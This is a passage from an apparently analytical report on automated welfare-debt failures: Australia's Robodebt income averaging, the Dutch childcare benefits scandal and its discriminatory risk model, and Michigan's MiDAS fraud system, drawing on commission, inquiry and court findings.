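Human Services had tested the effect of averaging before the scheme reached Cabinet. According to the royal commission, the department's 2014 analysis showed that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some of those people may still have owed money, so the figure is not a rate of false accusations. Another internal document, from December 2014, recorded that averaging increased debts by 13 percent. Officials in the compliance branch had figures showing that the errors favoured the department overall, as the revenue motive described earlier would predict.

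The method failed so often because few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed records from 2010-11 to 2018-19 in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) and summarised the results in The Conversation. The benefits he studied covered about 91 percent of the people the scheme reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment and student payments and between 5 and 10 percent of those on parenting payments.

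More than 90 percent of the people with unstable incomes had periods when their fortnightly earnings differed from their average by more than $100, and more than 80 percent had periods when the difference exceeded $200. Many people also moved on or off benefits during the year. About 783,000 people were on the main unemployment payment at the start of 2015-16, and over the year roughly 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. The person in the worked example was therefore fairly typical, and an official could have found this out from the department's own data.

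### How averaging disappeared from the proposal

The idea for Robodebt came from Human Services' compliance branch early in 2014, almost a year before Morrison became minister. In a June minute, Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, wrote that the law was no barrier. He cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging in specified circumstances, but the royal commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the section. One of the department's lawyers worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman told a colleague that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing.

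Human Services presented the idea to Social Services in October 2014. One Social Services official who attended meetings that month later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found it laughable, and another said they had wanted to swear. Neither had let Human Services know. On 7 November David Mason, a policy official at Social Services, advised his colleagues that averaging did not accord with the legislation, that the debts could be wrong and that he could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court. On 18 December a lawyer in the same department added a one-sentence opinion that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this advice to Human Services before Christmas.

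Human Services had meanwhile drafted a budget proposal. The version of 12 December openly described "income smoothing", another name for averaging. In the attached checklist, officials stated that the legal risk had been assessed and that the scheme needed no legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted the department's lawyers about either statement. In January, Ryman asked for legal advice on whether the department could require people to respond online and whether it could apply the tax data automatically if they didn't. The lawyers answered those questions but did not address whether averaging was lawful.

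On 30 December Morrison, a week into the job, asked Campbell for a brief on how her department protected the welfare system and how it might do so better. The brief included the compliance branch's proposal. A draft from 15 January still described averaging plainly and acknowledged that it would need a change in policy and perhaps in law. The next day Andrew Whitecross of Social Services told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, that the method was not consistent with the legislation. Social Services then sent its objections to Human Services.

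Human Services responded by changing how it described the proposal. In the draft it sent to Social Services on 23 January, Withnell had removed every mention of smoothing, averaging or apportioning, and of the need for new legislation. The final minute to ministers, dated 12 February, included Social Services' advice that the scheme would require legislation, but a reader could not easily have seen that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

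By 3 March, eleven days later, officials had prepared a budget proposal that also dropped the warning about legislation. It left out averaging, stated that no legislation was required, and promised that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

The two commissions differ on how Social Services came to accept this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. On this account, Social Services withdrew its objection because Human Services had deceived it. The royal commission doubted that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed. The planned number of reviews was still 866,857, and the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1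 billion. The royal commission accepted that Wilson did not know averaging would go ahead, but concluded that she had avoided looking too closely. Both accounts could be true, since people are easier to deceive when they would rather not check what they are told.

Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which decides on spending, approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, twelve weeks after Morrison's request. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio alone. Committee members relied mainly on summaries by the Department of Finance and paid little attention to the proposals attached to them. The royal commission concluded that ministers who did not know the scheme's history were likely to be misled.

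This episode meets the earlier test for overclaiming. According to the proposal, the scheme needed no legislation, but Social Services had written advice to the contrary from three months before. A minister could have asked to see the advice, but nothing in the final proposal suggested that any existed.

### The people affected

The scheme lasted until 2019 under several names. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from the agency that succeeded Human Services, lists four. The department made some changes, such as adding a manual step in 2017 before it calculated an averaged debt, but it kept using income averaging. In the financial years from 2017-18 to 2019-20, it used averaging in 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations.

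In 2020 the government agreed to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. This larger figure presumably includes people who had not yet paid anything and so were owed no refund.

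The false accusation rate is unknown, because neither number is a count of people who owed nothing. The government refunded and cancelled the debts because averaging could not lawfully prove them, and it did not then establish what each person had actually earned. Some recipients had been overpaid, by unknown amounts. The evidence on unstable earnings suggests that most of the debt amounts were wrong, but it does not show how many should have been zero.

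The department announced that about 80 percent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had resulted in a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80 percent included debts based only on income averaging. In the scheme's next phase, after the department made it easier to respond, about 48 percent of people who got an initial letter ended up with no debt.

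The royal commission heard that people felt vilified and exhausted, that some paid money they did not owe because they could not face disputing it, and that some considered suicide. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence. The commission linked a third death to a letter from the scheme and was confident that there had been others, though the agency had no figures and it is hard to see how anyone could collect reliable ones. In one case, the department had known since September 2015 that a man had reported suicidal thoughts, but nobody had added the marker for vulnerable people to his file.

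These markers were the main protection for people in difficulty, but they covered too few people. Human Services decided that recent release from prison and heavy caring responsibilities were not relevant to a debt review. For at least part of the scheme, it offered staff help only to people with a current marker, which excluded those whose records showed only earlier problems.

Ministers made the accusations more damaging by conflating mistaken overpayments with fraud. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from February 2016, knew that fraud was a very small part of the problem and did not correct the impression. It also found that he had abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Staff also suffered, and one reported hearing several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with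 post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Two commissions on the cause

In its preface, the royal commission stressed how far public servants were "prepared to go to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It described a department under intense pressure, where people who thought the proposal was not ready either kept quiet or were not heard. It attributed the failure to give Morrison frank advice to the government's budget expectations and to his direction to develop the proposal.

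The National Anti-Corruption Commission had the narrower task of deciding whether each of the six people had engaged in corrupt conduct, a legal category that includes the dishonest exercise of public office. It found that two had and four had not.

| Person and role at the time | Royal commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Engaged in conduct designed to mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Corrupt: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
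| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew the 2015 proposal was misleading and stayed silent | Not corrupt |
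| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry | Not corrupt |

It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. It also did not clear the others of poor administration. It agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms, but noted that even serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

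The royal commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The royal commission held that he had signed a minute warning that legislation was needed, then put forward a proposal stating that it was not, and should have asked what had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought this expected too much of a minister handling 51 proposals in about six weeks. It reasoned that if he had asked, Social Services would probably have assured him that the scheme now complied with the law. It also rejected the idea that he had wanted to avoid legislation. Morrison swore that he had never asked for that, and every official from the two departments who gave evidence to the commission confirmed that he had not asked them for it.

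The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct to the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable, and unreasonable pressure from Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who supervised the work. These findings concern one man's conduct, so they are not a complete rival explanation of the scheme.

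Morrison did not instruct officials to get around the law, but the royal commission's explanation could still hold, because officials can act on what they think a minister wants. The Canberra Times' *Govt no has to prove how serious it is about restoring APS* reports that Morrison told the royal commission that once he had set the direction, it was the department's job to "get on and deliver it". Officials also had their own reasons to avoid legislation. A law to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively. The royal commission was certain that such a law would have met opposition in parliament and from the public, so the savings might never have been made.

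How the two explanations relate depends on why Golightly pushed her staff. If she felt pressure from the minister or from Campbell, the cause identified by the National Anti-Corruption Commission was itself a result of the one identified by the royal commission. If she was simply a demanding manager, the two causes are separate. She is not on the National Anti-Corruption Commission's list of witnesses, and the surviving emails are better evidence of her urgency than of the reasons for it.

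Morrison's arrival was probably not the original cause. Ryman misread the law in June 2014, and officials had ticked the box for "no legislation" eleven days before Morrison took office. A political cause is still possible because the government's wider push for savings had already begun, but it would have to be the ordinary pressure of an incoming government trying to fix the budget. Levine's theory that cutbacks remove the people who check does not fit well either, because both departments had lawyers, and those at Social Services spotted the problem before the scheme went to Cabinet.

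Political distress is much easier to see in 2017, when newspapers were reporting wrongful debts and the Ombudsman was investigating. Tudge wanted to save face, according to the royal commission, and officials misled the Ombudsman, disregarded tribunal rulings and never took delivery of a critical consultants' report. This closely fits the theory of blame avoidance. But the scheme itself had created that distress, so the distress can help explain why Robodebt lasted four years but not why the government adopted it.

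The rushed timetable poses a similar problem for both commissions' accounts of 2015. The royal commission accepted that tight deadlines were common in the budget process, though it thought this one too short for such a large and complex scheme. If pressure for savings and a short deadline were enough to make officials deceive Cabinet, similar deception should have appeared elsewhere in the same budget. Neither commission was asked to check whether officials had misdescribed any of the portfolio's other 50 proposals.

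## Inquiry evidence: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The evidence of distress is stronger in the Dutch case than in the Australian one. The tax office was making large cuts after years of paying benefits through an inadequate computer system, and a television report on benefit fraud led it to rush a risk model into use. How much harm the model did is harder to determine. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. But the model chose applications for staff to check and, unlike Robodebt, never calculated a debt. The ruinous bills came from a strict reading of the law.

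Childcare benefit dates from 2005. Parents pay a nursery or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost, with a larger share for parents on low incomes. The Benefits Service, a branch of the tax office, pays the money in advance, settles the account later and recovers any excess. A separate ministry, Social Affairs for most of this period, has been responsible for childcare policy.

### An agency short of money, then under attack

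Before the benefits system began, the tax office warned that it was not equipped to run it, according to the inquiry report of the Dutch House of Representatives. The first computer system could not handle the number of changes that people reported. Payments came late, and some benefits restarted after staff had stopped them. In 2007 the tax office decided to replace the system by January 2009, but the new one did not go live until December 2011. Until then, staff checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. A parent could repeat a mistake for years before hearing about it, and then owe the money for all those years.

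In 2010, with these problems unsolved, the cabinet ordered the tax office to save a further €172.5 million a year, bringing the total to €395 million. The Benefits Service got no extra staff. In its supervision plan for 2011, it wrote that efficiency might need more weight, that staff would question people beforehand less often, and that people would have to object afterwards more often. Frans Weekers, then the junior finance minister, testified that the tax office had closed buildings to keep staff. This evidence gives little direct support to Levine's theory that cutbacks remove the people who check, though staffing records for the legal and quality-control teams would be a better test.

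In 2007 the state also overspent its €1.6 billion budget for the benefit by €0.5 billion, partly because the number of children with childminders had risen by 227 percent in two years. Some of the growth was legal but unintended, such as neighbours being paid to mind each other's children. The Education Ministry, then responsible for childcare, argued with the Finance Ministry about whose budget should cover the overspend. The inquiry found that the ministries did not discuss the consequences for parents in those talks.

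Political pressure began with a savings target. In its 2010 agreement, the coalition counted on saving €180 million a year through tougher action against welfare fraud. The tax office estimated in 2011 that childcare benefit could contribute €10 million a year, but €25 million was needed to reach the total. Under pressure from the Finance Ministry and the prime minister's department, the Ministry of Social Affairs raised the figure to €25 million without a plan to collect the difference. This is overclaiming as defined earlier, because the government already had the lower estimate.

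Two years later, on Sunday 21 April 2013, the current affairs programme *Brandpunt* reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria, and a political uproar followed. Four days after the broadcast, the head of the tax office, Peter Veld, met the director of the Benefits Service, Gerard Blankestijn, and a team leader, Paul Veringmeier. They decided to speed up work on a risk model, and staff developed, tested and introduced it between 27 and 30 April, the long weekend of the king's inauguration. Blankestijn testified that the reason was the uproar in politics and the media.

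The Benefits Service had wanted such a model since at least 2012, however, when it invited three consulting firms to present ideas and chose Deloitte. Its managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013, five days before the broadcast. If a coder treats that as the adoption date, the agency was in financial distress, because the two-year window includes a round of government-wide cuts in April 2012 and a coalition agreement later that year that imposed €450 million of savings on the tax office. The only evidence of political distress in that window is the €25 million savings target for fraud, and it is debatable whether a target of that size threatened anyone. If the adoption date is 25 April, the agency was clearly in both kinds of distress.

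The political storm explains why a planned pilot became a live system within two weeks, but not why the Benefits Service chose a risk model. Nobody wrote a functional design or assessed the effect on data protection. The rush may not explain the missing assessment, since Veringmeier testified that such assessments were not customary in 2013.

### What the risk classification model did

The model was meant to find incorrect applications before the Benefits Service paid them. The computer system drafted a decision for each application and once a month turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions. A member of staff checked applications with high risk scores by hand.

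Over the weekend of the launch, experienced staff proposed the indicators. For childcare benefit, they included income, being single and the age of the applicant's citizen service number. The number shows when the government issued it, and a number issued long after the holder's birth suggests that the holder immigrated. For rent benefit, the indicators included Dutch nationality, the number of times the applicant had moved and whether the rent was divisible by ten. The Benefits Service did not test in advance whether any of these indicators predicted errors. Deloitte's method weighed all the indicators together and was trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect.

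Training on such data carries two risks. If staff mostly check applications that the model has selected, later versions learn mainly about the kinds of people already under suspicion. Checking a random sample of applications as well would correct this. The other risk is confusing "incorrect" applications with fraudulent ones, which the inquiry found the Benefits Service did when it used the scores.

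In a 2016 presentation, Deloitte warned that the Benefits Service was not retraining the model regularly and that its staff did not understand the risk scores. Staff were still using the scores more and more, including in one-off enforcement campaigns. Staff reviewing an application could see the applicant's nationality in the payment system, and the Dutch data protection authority found that they looked at it.

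A second, older and cruder selection rule was used alongside the model. Staff called it "hot/hor", from the Dutch for "high benefit, high risk", and it flagged anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. The tax office had borrowed the idea from its checks on value-added tax, where it picks out large claims by businesses. This fits the observation that managers under threat choose solutions they already know. When applied to childcare benefit, the rule picks out the poorest parents, because they receive the highest reimbursement.

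The Benefits Service gave an advisory committee these figures in December 2019, comparing the group ranked as the highest risk with other applicants:

| Characteristic | Highest-risk group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
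| Not a Dutch national | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| At least three children in childcare | 12.0% | 6.2% |

The differences in income and family situation are larger than the difference in nationality. This is partly because a single parent on a low income who uses a lot of childcare will receive a large benefit. The figures do not show how much the nationality indicator added, because foreign nationals may have had lower incomes or used more childcare. Finding out would require running the model again without that indicator. The government told parliament in 2021 that demography explained part of the pattern but that it could not rule out bias.

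### How nationality entered

The Dutch House of Representatives quotes the data protection authority's three findings against the tax office. The Benefits Service kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities from at least January 2016 to June 2020, used applicants' nationality for an indicator in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and used their nationality to search for organised fraud from at least January 2016 to February 2019. The authority found all three practices unlawful, and the second and third also discriminatory. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in 2021.

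The Benefits Service had a reason to record nationality, because foreign nationals need a valid residence permit to receive benefits. But a foreigner with a permit has the same right to benefits as a Dutch citizen. Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chairman, testified that the Benefits Service had no objective justification for treating the two differently in a risk model.

Accounts of the scandal often confuse foreign nationality with dual nationality. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. According to Wolfsen, the model's nationality indicator only distinguished Dutch from non-Dutch applicants, so a second passport would not have raised a Dutch citizen's score. An immigrant who had become Dutch could still have received a higher score because of the age of their citizen service number. Second nationalities were stored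 in the payment system, which in January 2020 still held them for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

Officials had been interested in nationality before Deloitte arrived. A July 2010 memo proposed an example scoring system that gave 10 points to an applicant with a foreign nationality and 30 to one from Nigeria or the Dominican Republic. A single parent got 5 points, while someone with savings lost 50. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the inquiry committee said it had not investigated whether officials meant to discriminate. The cabinet and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights have both concluded that there was institutional racism at the tax office.

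### Whole groups under suspicion

In August 2013 the tax office set up a team called CAF to pursue "facilitators", people or organisations that helped others commit fraud. Childminder agencies, which match parents with childminders, were an obvious target. If an agency looked suspicious, the team treated its customers as suspects too.

The best-known operation, CAF 11, began in October 2013 with an agency in Eindhoven. On 1 September 2014 the managers of the Benefits Service decided to stop payments to the agency's customers and ask them to prove they were entitled to the benefit. An internal legal memo examined the operation in 2017, as did a report by the national ombudsman, who counted 232 families. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whose payments stopped without a call or a letter, later read in her file how staff had discussed her and other parents who used the same childcare provider.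 She told the inquiry that the staff's approach had been to punish the parents and set everything to zero.

Some of the CAF team's targets came from a joint project with health inspectors. The project examined 88 childminder agencies and passed 14 to the team. It was based on the assumption that an agency with poor childcare was also likely to break financial rules. The investigators who had suggested this link advised the government to check whether it existed, but nobody did. The CAF team also searched by nationality, and in 2014 the Benefits Service had staff search for Ghanaian citizens.

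The tax office also kept a fraud register, FSV, from November 2013 to February 2020. It contained details of at least 244,273 people, and about 4,500 employees had access. It recorded proven fraud alongside anonymous tips and suspicions that staff had never investigated or had already disproved. People did not know they were on the register, even if they asked to see their data, so they could not correct mistakes. They stayed on it for almost five years on average.

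By the end of 2019, the Benefits Service had entered 9,084 people in the register, under 4 percent of the total, so most entries concerned tax. For these people, an entry could mean manual checks of every application and repeated demands for evidence. At least 400 people waited more than a year for a final decision because of their entry. An entry could also lead the tax office to refuse a personal repayment plan without looking at the person's circumstances, which made an existing debt much harder to manage.

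### How a small shortfall cost the whole benefit

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves and be able to prove it. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €11,500 a year. The parent receives €10,000 in benefit and must contribute the other €1,500, but can document paying only €1,400.

In general, let b be the benefit, r the required contribution and c the part of it that the parent can document. A proportional correction recovers

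b(1 − c/r),

which in this case is €10,000 × (1 − 1,400/1,500), or about €667. The all-or-nothing rule recovers the whole of b whenever c is smaller than r, so the parent owes €10,000 because €100 is missing. If the same thing happened three years in a row, the debt would be €30,000.

The rule combined two interpretations of the law. Under the first, a parent whose claim had any defect had no right to any of the benefit. Under the second, the Benefits Service had to recover everything it had paid to parents who had no right to it. The House of Representatives lists mistakes that cost parents their entire benefit, including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing signature and a missing address for the child. Debts often reached tens of thousands of euros. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the 2024 inquiry, spoke of a letter demanding €125,000 at short notice, according to the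 House's *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

Poorer parents had the most to lose. If €100 was missing, a well-paid parent who received €3,000 towards the same childcare would have to repay €3,000, while the parent in the example would have to repay €10,000 with less money to do it.

The Ministry of Social Affairs pressed the agency to enforce this rule. In May 2013, a month after the Bulgarian fraud story, Veld again warned the ministry about the effect of the recoveries on parents. A senior official there insisted that they go ahead, and they began in June. Veld testified that he had delayed them for a long time, to the ministry's annoyance, and had learned that an official sometimes has to refuse. In late 2014 or early 2015, the Benefits Service proposed basing the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid, possibly with a fine. If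 the benefit covers a fixed share of those costs, the parent in the example would repay about €87 before any fine.

### The court that agreed

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefits disputes, upheld both parts of the strict reading for years despite many signs of the damage. A parent could therefore appeal, show that only €100 was missing and still lose. A low reversal rate in these cases would have been evidence that the Benefits Service was following the court's reading of the law, but not that parents had committed fraud.

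The court's approval, which it based on the law, also gave the Benefits Service a defence of the rule and discouraged ministers from softening it. Weekers told the inquiry that tax law had a hardship clause that let him make exceptions, but benefits law had none. He would have needed Social Affairs to agree before he could let parents keep money that, on the court's reading, they had no right to.

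In March 2017 the court ruled that the Benefits Service could not end payments merely because it suspected misuse and had to suspend them instead. This made operations such as CAF 11 unlawful but left the all-or-nothing rule in place. The court abandoned its strict reading of the law on 23 October 2019. It held that parents who had paid part of their costs could keep a proportional benefit, and that the Benefits Service could consider their circumstances when recovering money. The court did this by reinterpreting the existing law, which suggests that it could have done so years earlier.

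This failure of oversight has no obvious connection to the tax office's budget. The judges did not work for the agency or share its savings target. The Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. It recommended moving the Division from the Council of State, which also advises the government on new laws, to the ordinary judiciary.

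### How much of the harm came from the model

Imagining a lottery in place of the model helps to separate the model's effect from that of the all-or-nothing rule. If the Benefits Service had chosen applications to check by lottery but kept the rule, staff would still have found missing signatures and unpaid contributions, and families would still have lost their whole allowance. The victims would have been more typical of parents, and there might have been fewer of them if the model was better than chance at finding errors.

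If the tax authority had kept the model but made proportional corrections, low-income and foreign parents would still have faced more checks than others, and the use of nationality would still have been discriminatory. But a parent with €100 missing would have received a bill for €667. The model therefore mainly affected who was checked, while the law and the people applying it determined how badly a mistake could hurt them.

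The dates support this, since the first large recoveries with serious consequences for families came between 2008 and 2010, at least three years before the model. CAF 11 started with suspicions about an agency, and the government maintains that the CAF team used risk scores to add information to fraud reports, not to choose its cases. Serious harm is also possible without a risk model. Bouwmeester compares the Dutch scandal with one in Norway, where the welfare agency misapplied European law, wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments and contributed to 80 wrongful fraud convictions.

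There is also evidence against the model. The government acknowledged in 2021 that people with the highest scores had a greater chance of a large correction, because being checked exposed them to the strict rule. The model and the €20,000 threshold selected similar people, so the same families could be selected repeatedly. The scores were also used beyond their original purpose. A screening team that helped to start CAF investigations received them. The Benefits Service used them to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and had agreed to supply indicators based on them to SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system.

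The government's account of the model's limited role deserves some caution. In December 2021 it told parliament that the Benefits Service had not used the model in connection with its CAF investigations, but in April 2022 it had to correct that statement.

Nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of the damage the model caused. The Finance Ministry gave the inquiry scorecards, some general software and training data from only two years, 2014 and 2019. The inputs, the model itself and the results of its runs were missing, so the committee could not reconstruct how it had worked. A list of which compensated parents the model had flagged before their troubles began would make the estimate much easier. On the current evidence, the all-or-nothing rule and the decisions to stop payments to whole groups probably account for most of the financial damage. The model and the nationality searches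 account for part of its unequal distribution.

### What the three investigations could establish

Parliament investigated the scandal twice. The first committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. The report described what happened to parents, including demands to repay tens of thousands of euros and fines of up to 100 percent of the supposed fraud. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

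The second committee, which the Dutch House of Representatives set up in February 2022, had to explain why the scandal had happened. It demanded internal documents from ministries and agencies, commissioned a university study of three decades of fraud policy, interviewed witnesses in private and held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023. In its February 2024 report, it concluded that the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts had all failed people. It blamed badly designed laws, a failure to distinguish mistakes from fraud, unlawful use of data, thoughtless budget cuts and plans for fraud enforcement to pay for itself. The committee, itself made up of members of parliament, also blamed parliamentarians and journalists for demanding a harder line.

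The documents and testimony are good evidence of who knew what, and of the link between the Bulgarian fraud story and the hurried launch. They are weaker evidence that budget cuts caused the scandal, because many agencies faced cuts. The employee insurance agency, UWV, had to save about €500 million from an operating budget of €2 to €2.5 billion. Its personal service to the unemployed suffered badly, but the national auditor judged in 2017 that it had carried out its core tasks adequately. The committee did not set out to compare agencies by the size of their cuts and the harm that followed.

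The data protection authority examined the narrower question of whether the tax office had handled personal data lawfully. Its finding on nationality is the best supported of all the findings about the model, because it checked the systems, the searches staff had run and the tax office's own statements. But finding a breach of data protection law does not establish how many parents lost money because of it, and the dates the authority gives start in 2016, well after the model's launch and the mass stoppage of payments in CAF 11.

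### People affected and redress in 2026

The figure of 26,000 is an estimate from the time of the first parliamentary report. It counts benefit recipients whom the tax office wrongly treated as fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, and excludes their children. It is not a false accusation rate, because nobody has established how many accusations the tax office made or how many were right.

The government has nearly finished its full assessments of parents' cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation can claim more through MijnHerstel, a government scheme that opened last winter, or through SGH, an independent foundation.

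SGH has become the main bottleneck. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that SGH settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675 if everyone entitled to extra compensation is to have an offer by the end of 2027. The target rate implies a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until the summer of 2029 to clear at 300 a month. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claims.

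In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support in the redress process (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). Deadlines have had little effect so far. When the Benefits Service misses the deadline for deciding a claim for actual losses, a parent can ask a court to set a new one. The Council of State ruled in December that it could not determine a realistic deadline, so it will keep allowing the standard two weeks (Raad van State, 2026, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*).

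The children's position is less settled. Some families lost custody of their children during the affair, and the government had promised to reassess every such file. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for now. In November, however, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to one affected parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If higher courts agree with the ruling, many more people could have a claim.

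## Court and audit evidence: Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched its MiDAS system in October 2013. Like Robodebt, MiDAS spread people's earnings evenly over time and treated the averages as actual earnings. As in the Netherlands, a modest overpayment could become a ruinous bill. MiDAS also automatically determined that people had intended to cheat, which Robodebt did not do.

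Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, in which officials and contractors testified under oath, and from the agency's later reviews of its own decisions. Because of those reviews, Michigan is the only one of the three cases with a measured rate of false accusations. The lawsuits provide less evidence about why the state wanted the system, since the judges only had to decide who might be liable.

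### A debt, an audit and a new contract

Of the three agencies, Michigan's was the most clearly in financial distress. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 percent, according to Carr, and falling revenue led the state to cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011. The agency had borrowed from the US Department of Labor and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around the same time, the state's auditor general found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties.

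The system has two possible adoption dates, based on its contracts. According to the December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, began running the project office around February 2010. FAST Enterprises signed the contract to supply the software on 29 August 2011. A coder using the 2011 date would record financial distress, because the two years before it include the 2010 debt, much of the period of spending cuts and the legislature's January 2011 memo. If CSG's start were the adoption date, whether the coder recorded distress would depend on how much the agency had borrowed by early 2010.

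Fraud penalties could not have repaid much of the debt. The state's fund for penalties and interest held about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), or about 4 percent of what the agency had owed. The audit probably explains the agency's choice of system better than the debt does. Auditors had criticised the agency for missing overpayments and not collecting penalties, and it bought software that detected overpayments and collected penalties. The theory of blame avoidance predicts this response, but before recording political distress, a coder would need the audit's exact date and some evidence that it threatened the agency's leaders.

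The agency also changed directors often. Stephen Geskey held the post from 2008 to 2011, and Sharon Moffett-Massey took over in April 2014, six months after the launch. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) describes the director appointed in October 2021 as the agency's "11th leader in as many years". Such turnover makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, but Levine's theory concerns a different problem, the loss of legal and checking staff. Testing that theory would require staffing records from before 2013.

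### From a flag to a garnished wage

Judge David Lawson, who heard the federal case against the contractors, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed what the agency called logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. A case went through these steps:

1. The software compared what employers had reported with what claimants had told the agency, and flagged any discrepancy. Staff could also open a case, for example after a former employer complained that a claimant had quit.
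2. If the agency had no weekly wage figures, it could spread an employer's total for a calendar quarter evenly over the weeks.
3. The software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, either by post or through an online account. Claimants had 14 days to answer on paper and 10 days online.
4. If the claimant did not answer in time, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
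5. The software recorded the decision, usually at night, and issued two notices with the same title and form number. It also sent a list of overpayments, with a penalty.
6. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.
7. If no appeal came, the software demanded repayment with interest. It then had state and federal tax refunds seized, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

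The agency spread the earnings of Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, evenly over 13 consecutive weeks in 2014. It found that she had earned exactly $733.45 each week and had therefore been overpaid $362 a week in benefits. It demanded the resulting $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824.

The fraud penalty was four times the overpayment for sums of $500 or more, and twice the overpayment for smaller sums. Before interest, someone overpaid by $499 owed $1,497, while someone overpaid by $500 owed $2,500. Honest mistakes carried no such penalty, so most of the bill depended on a finding about the claimant's intent, which MiDAS had no means of investigating.

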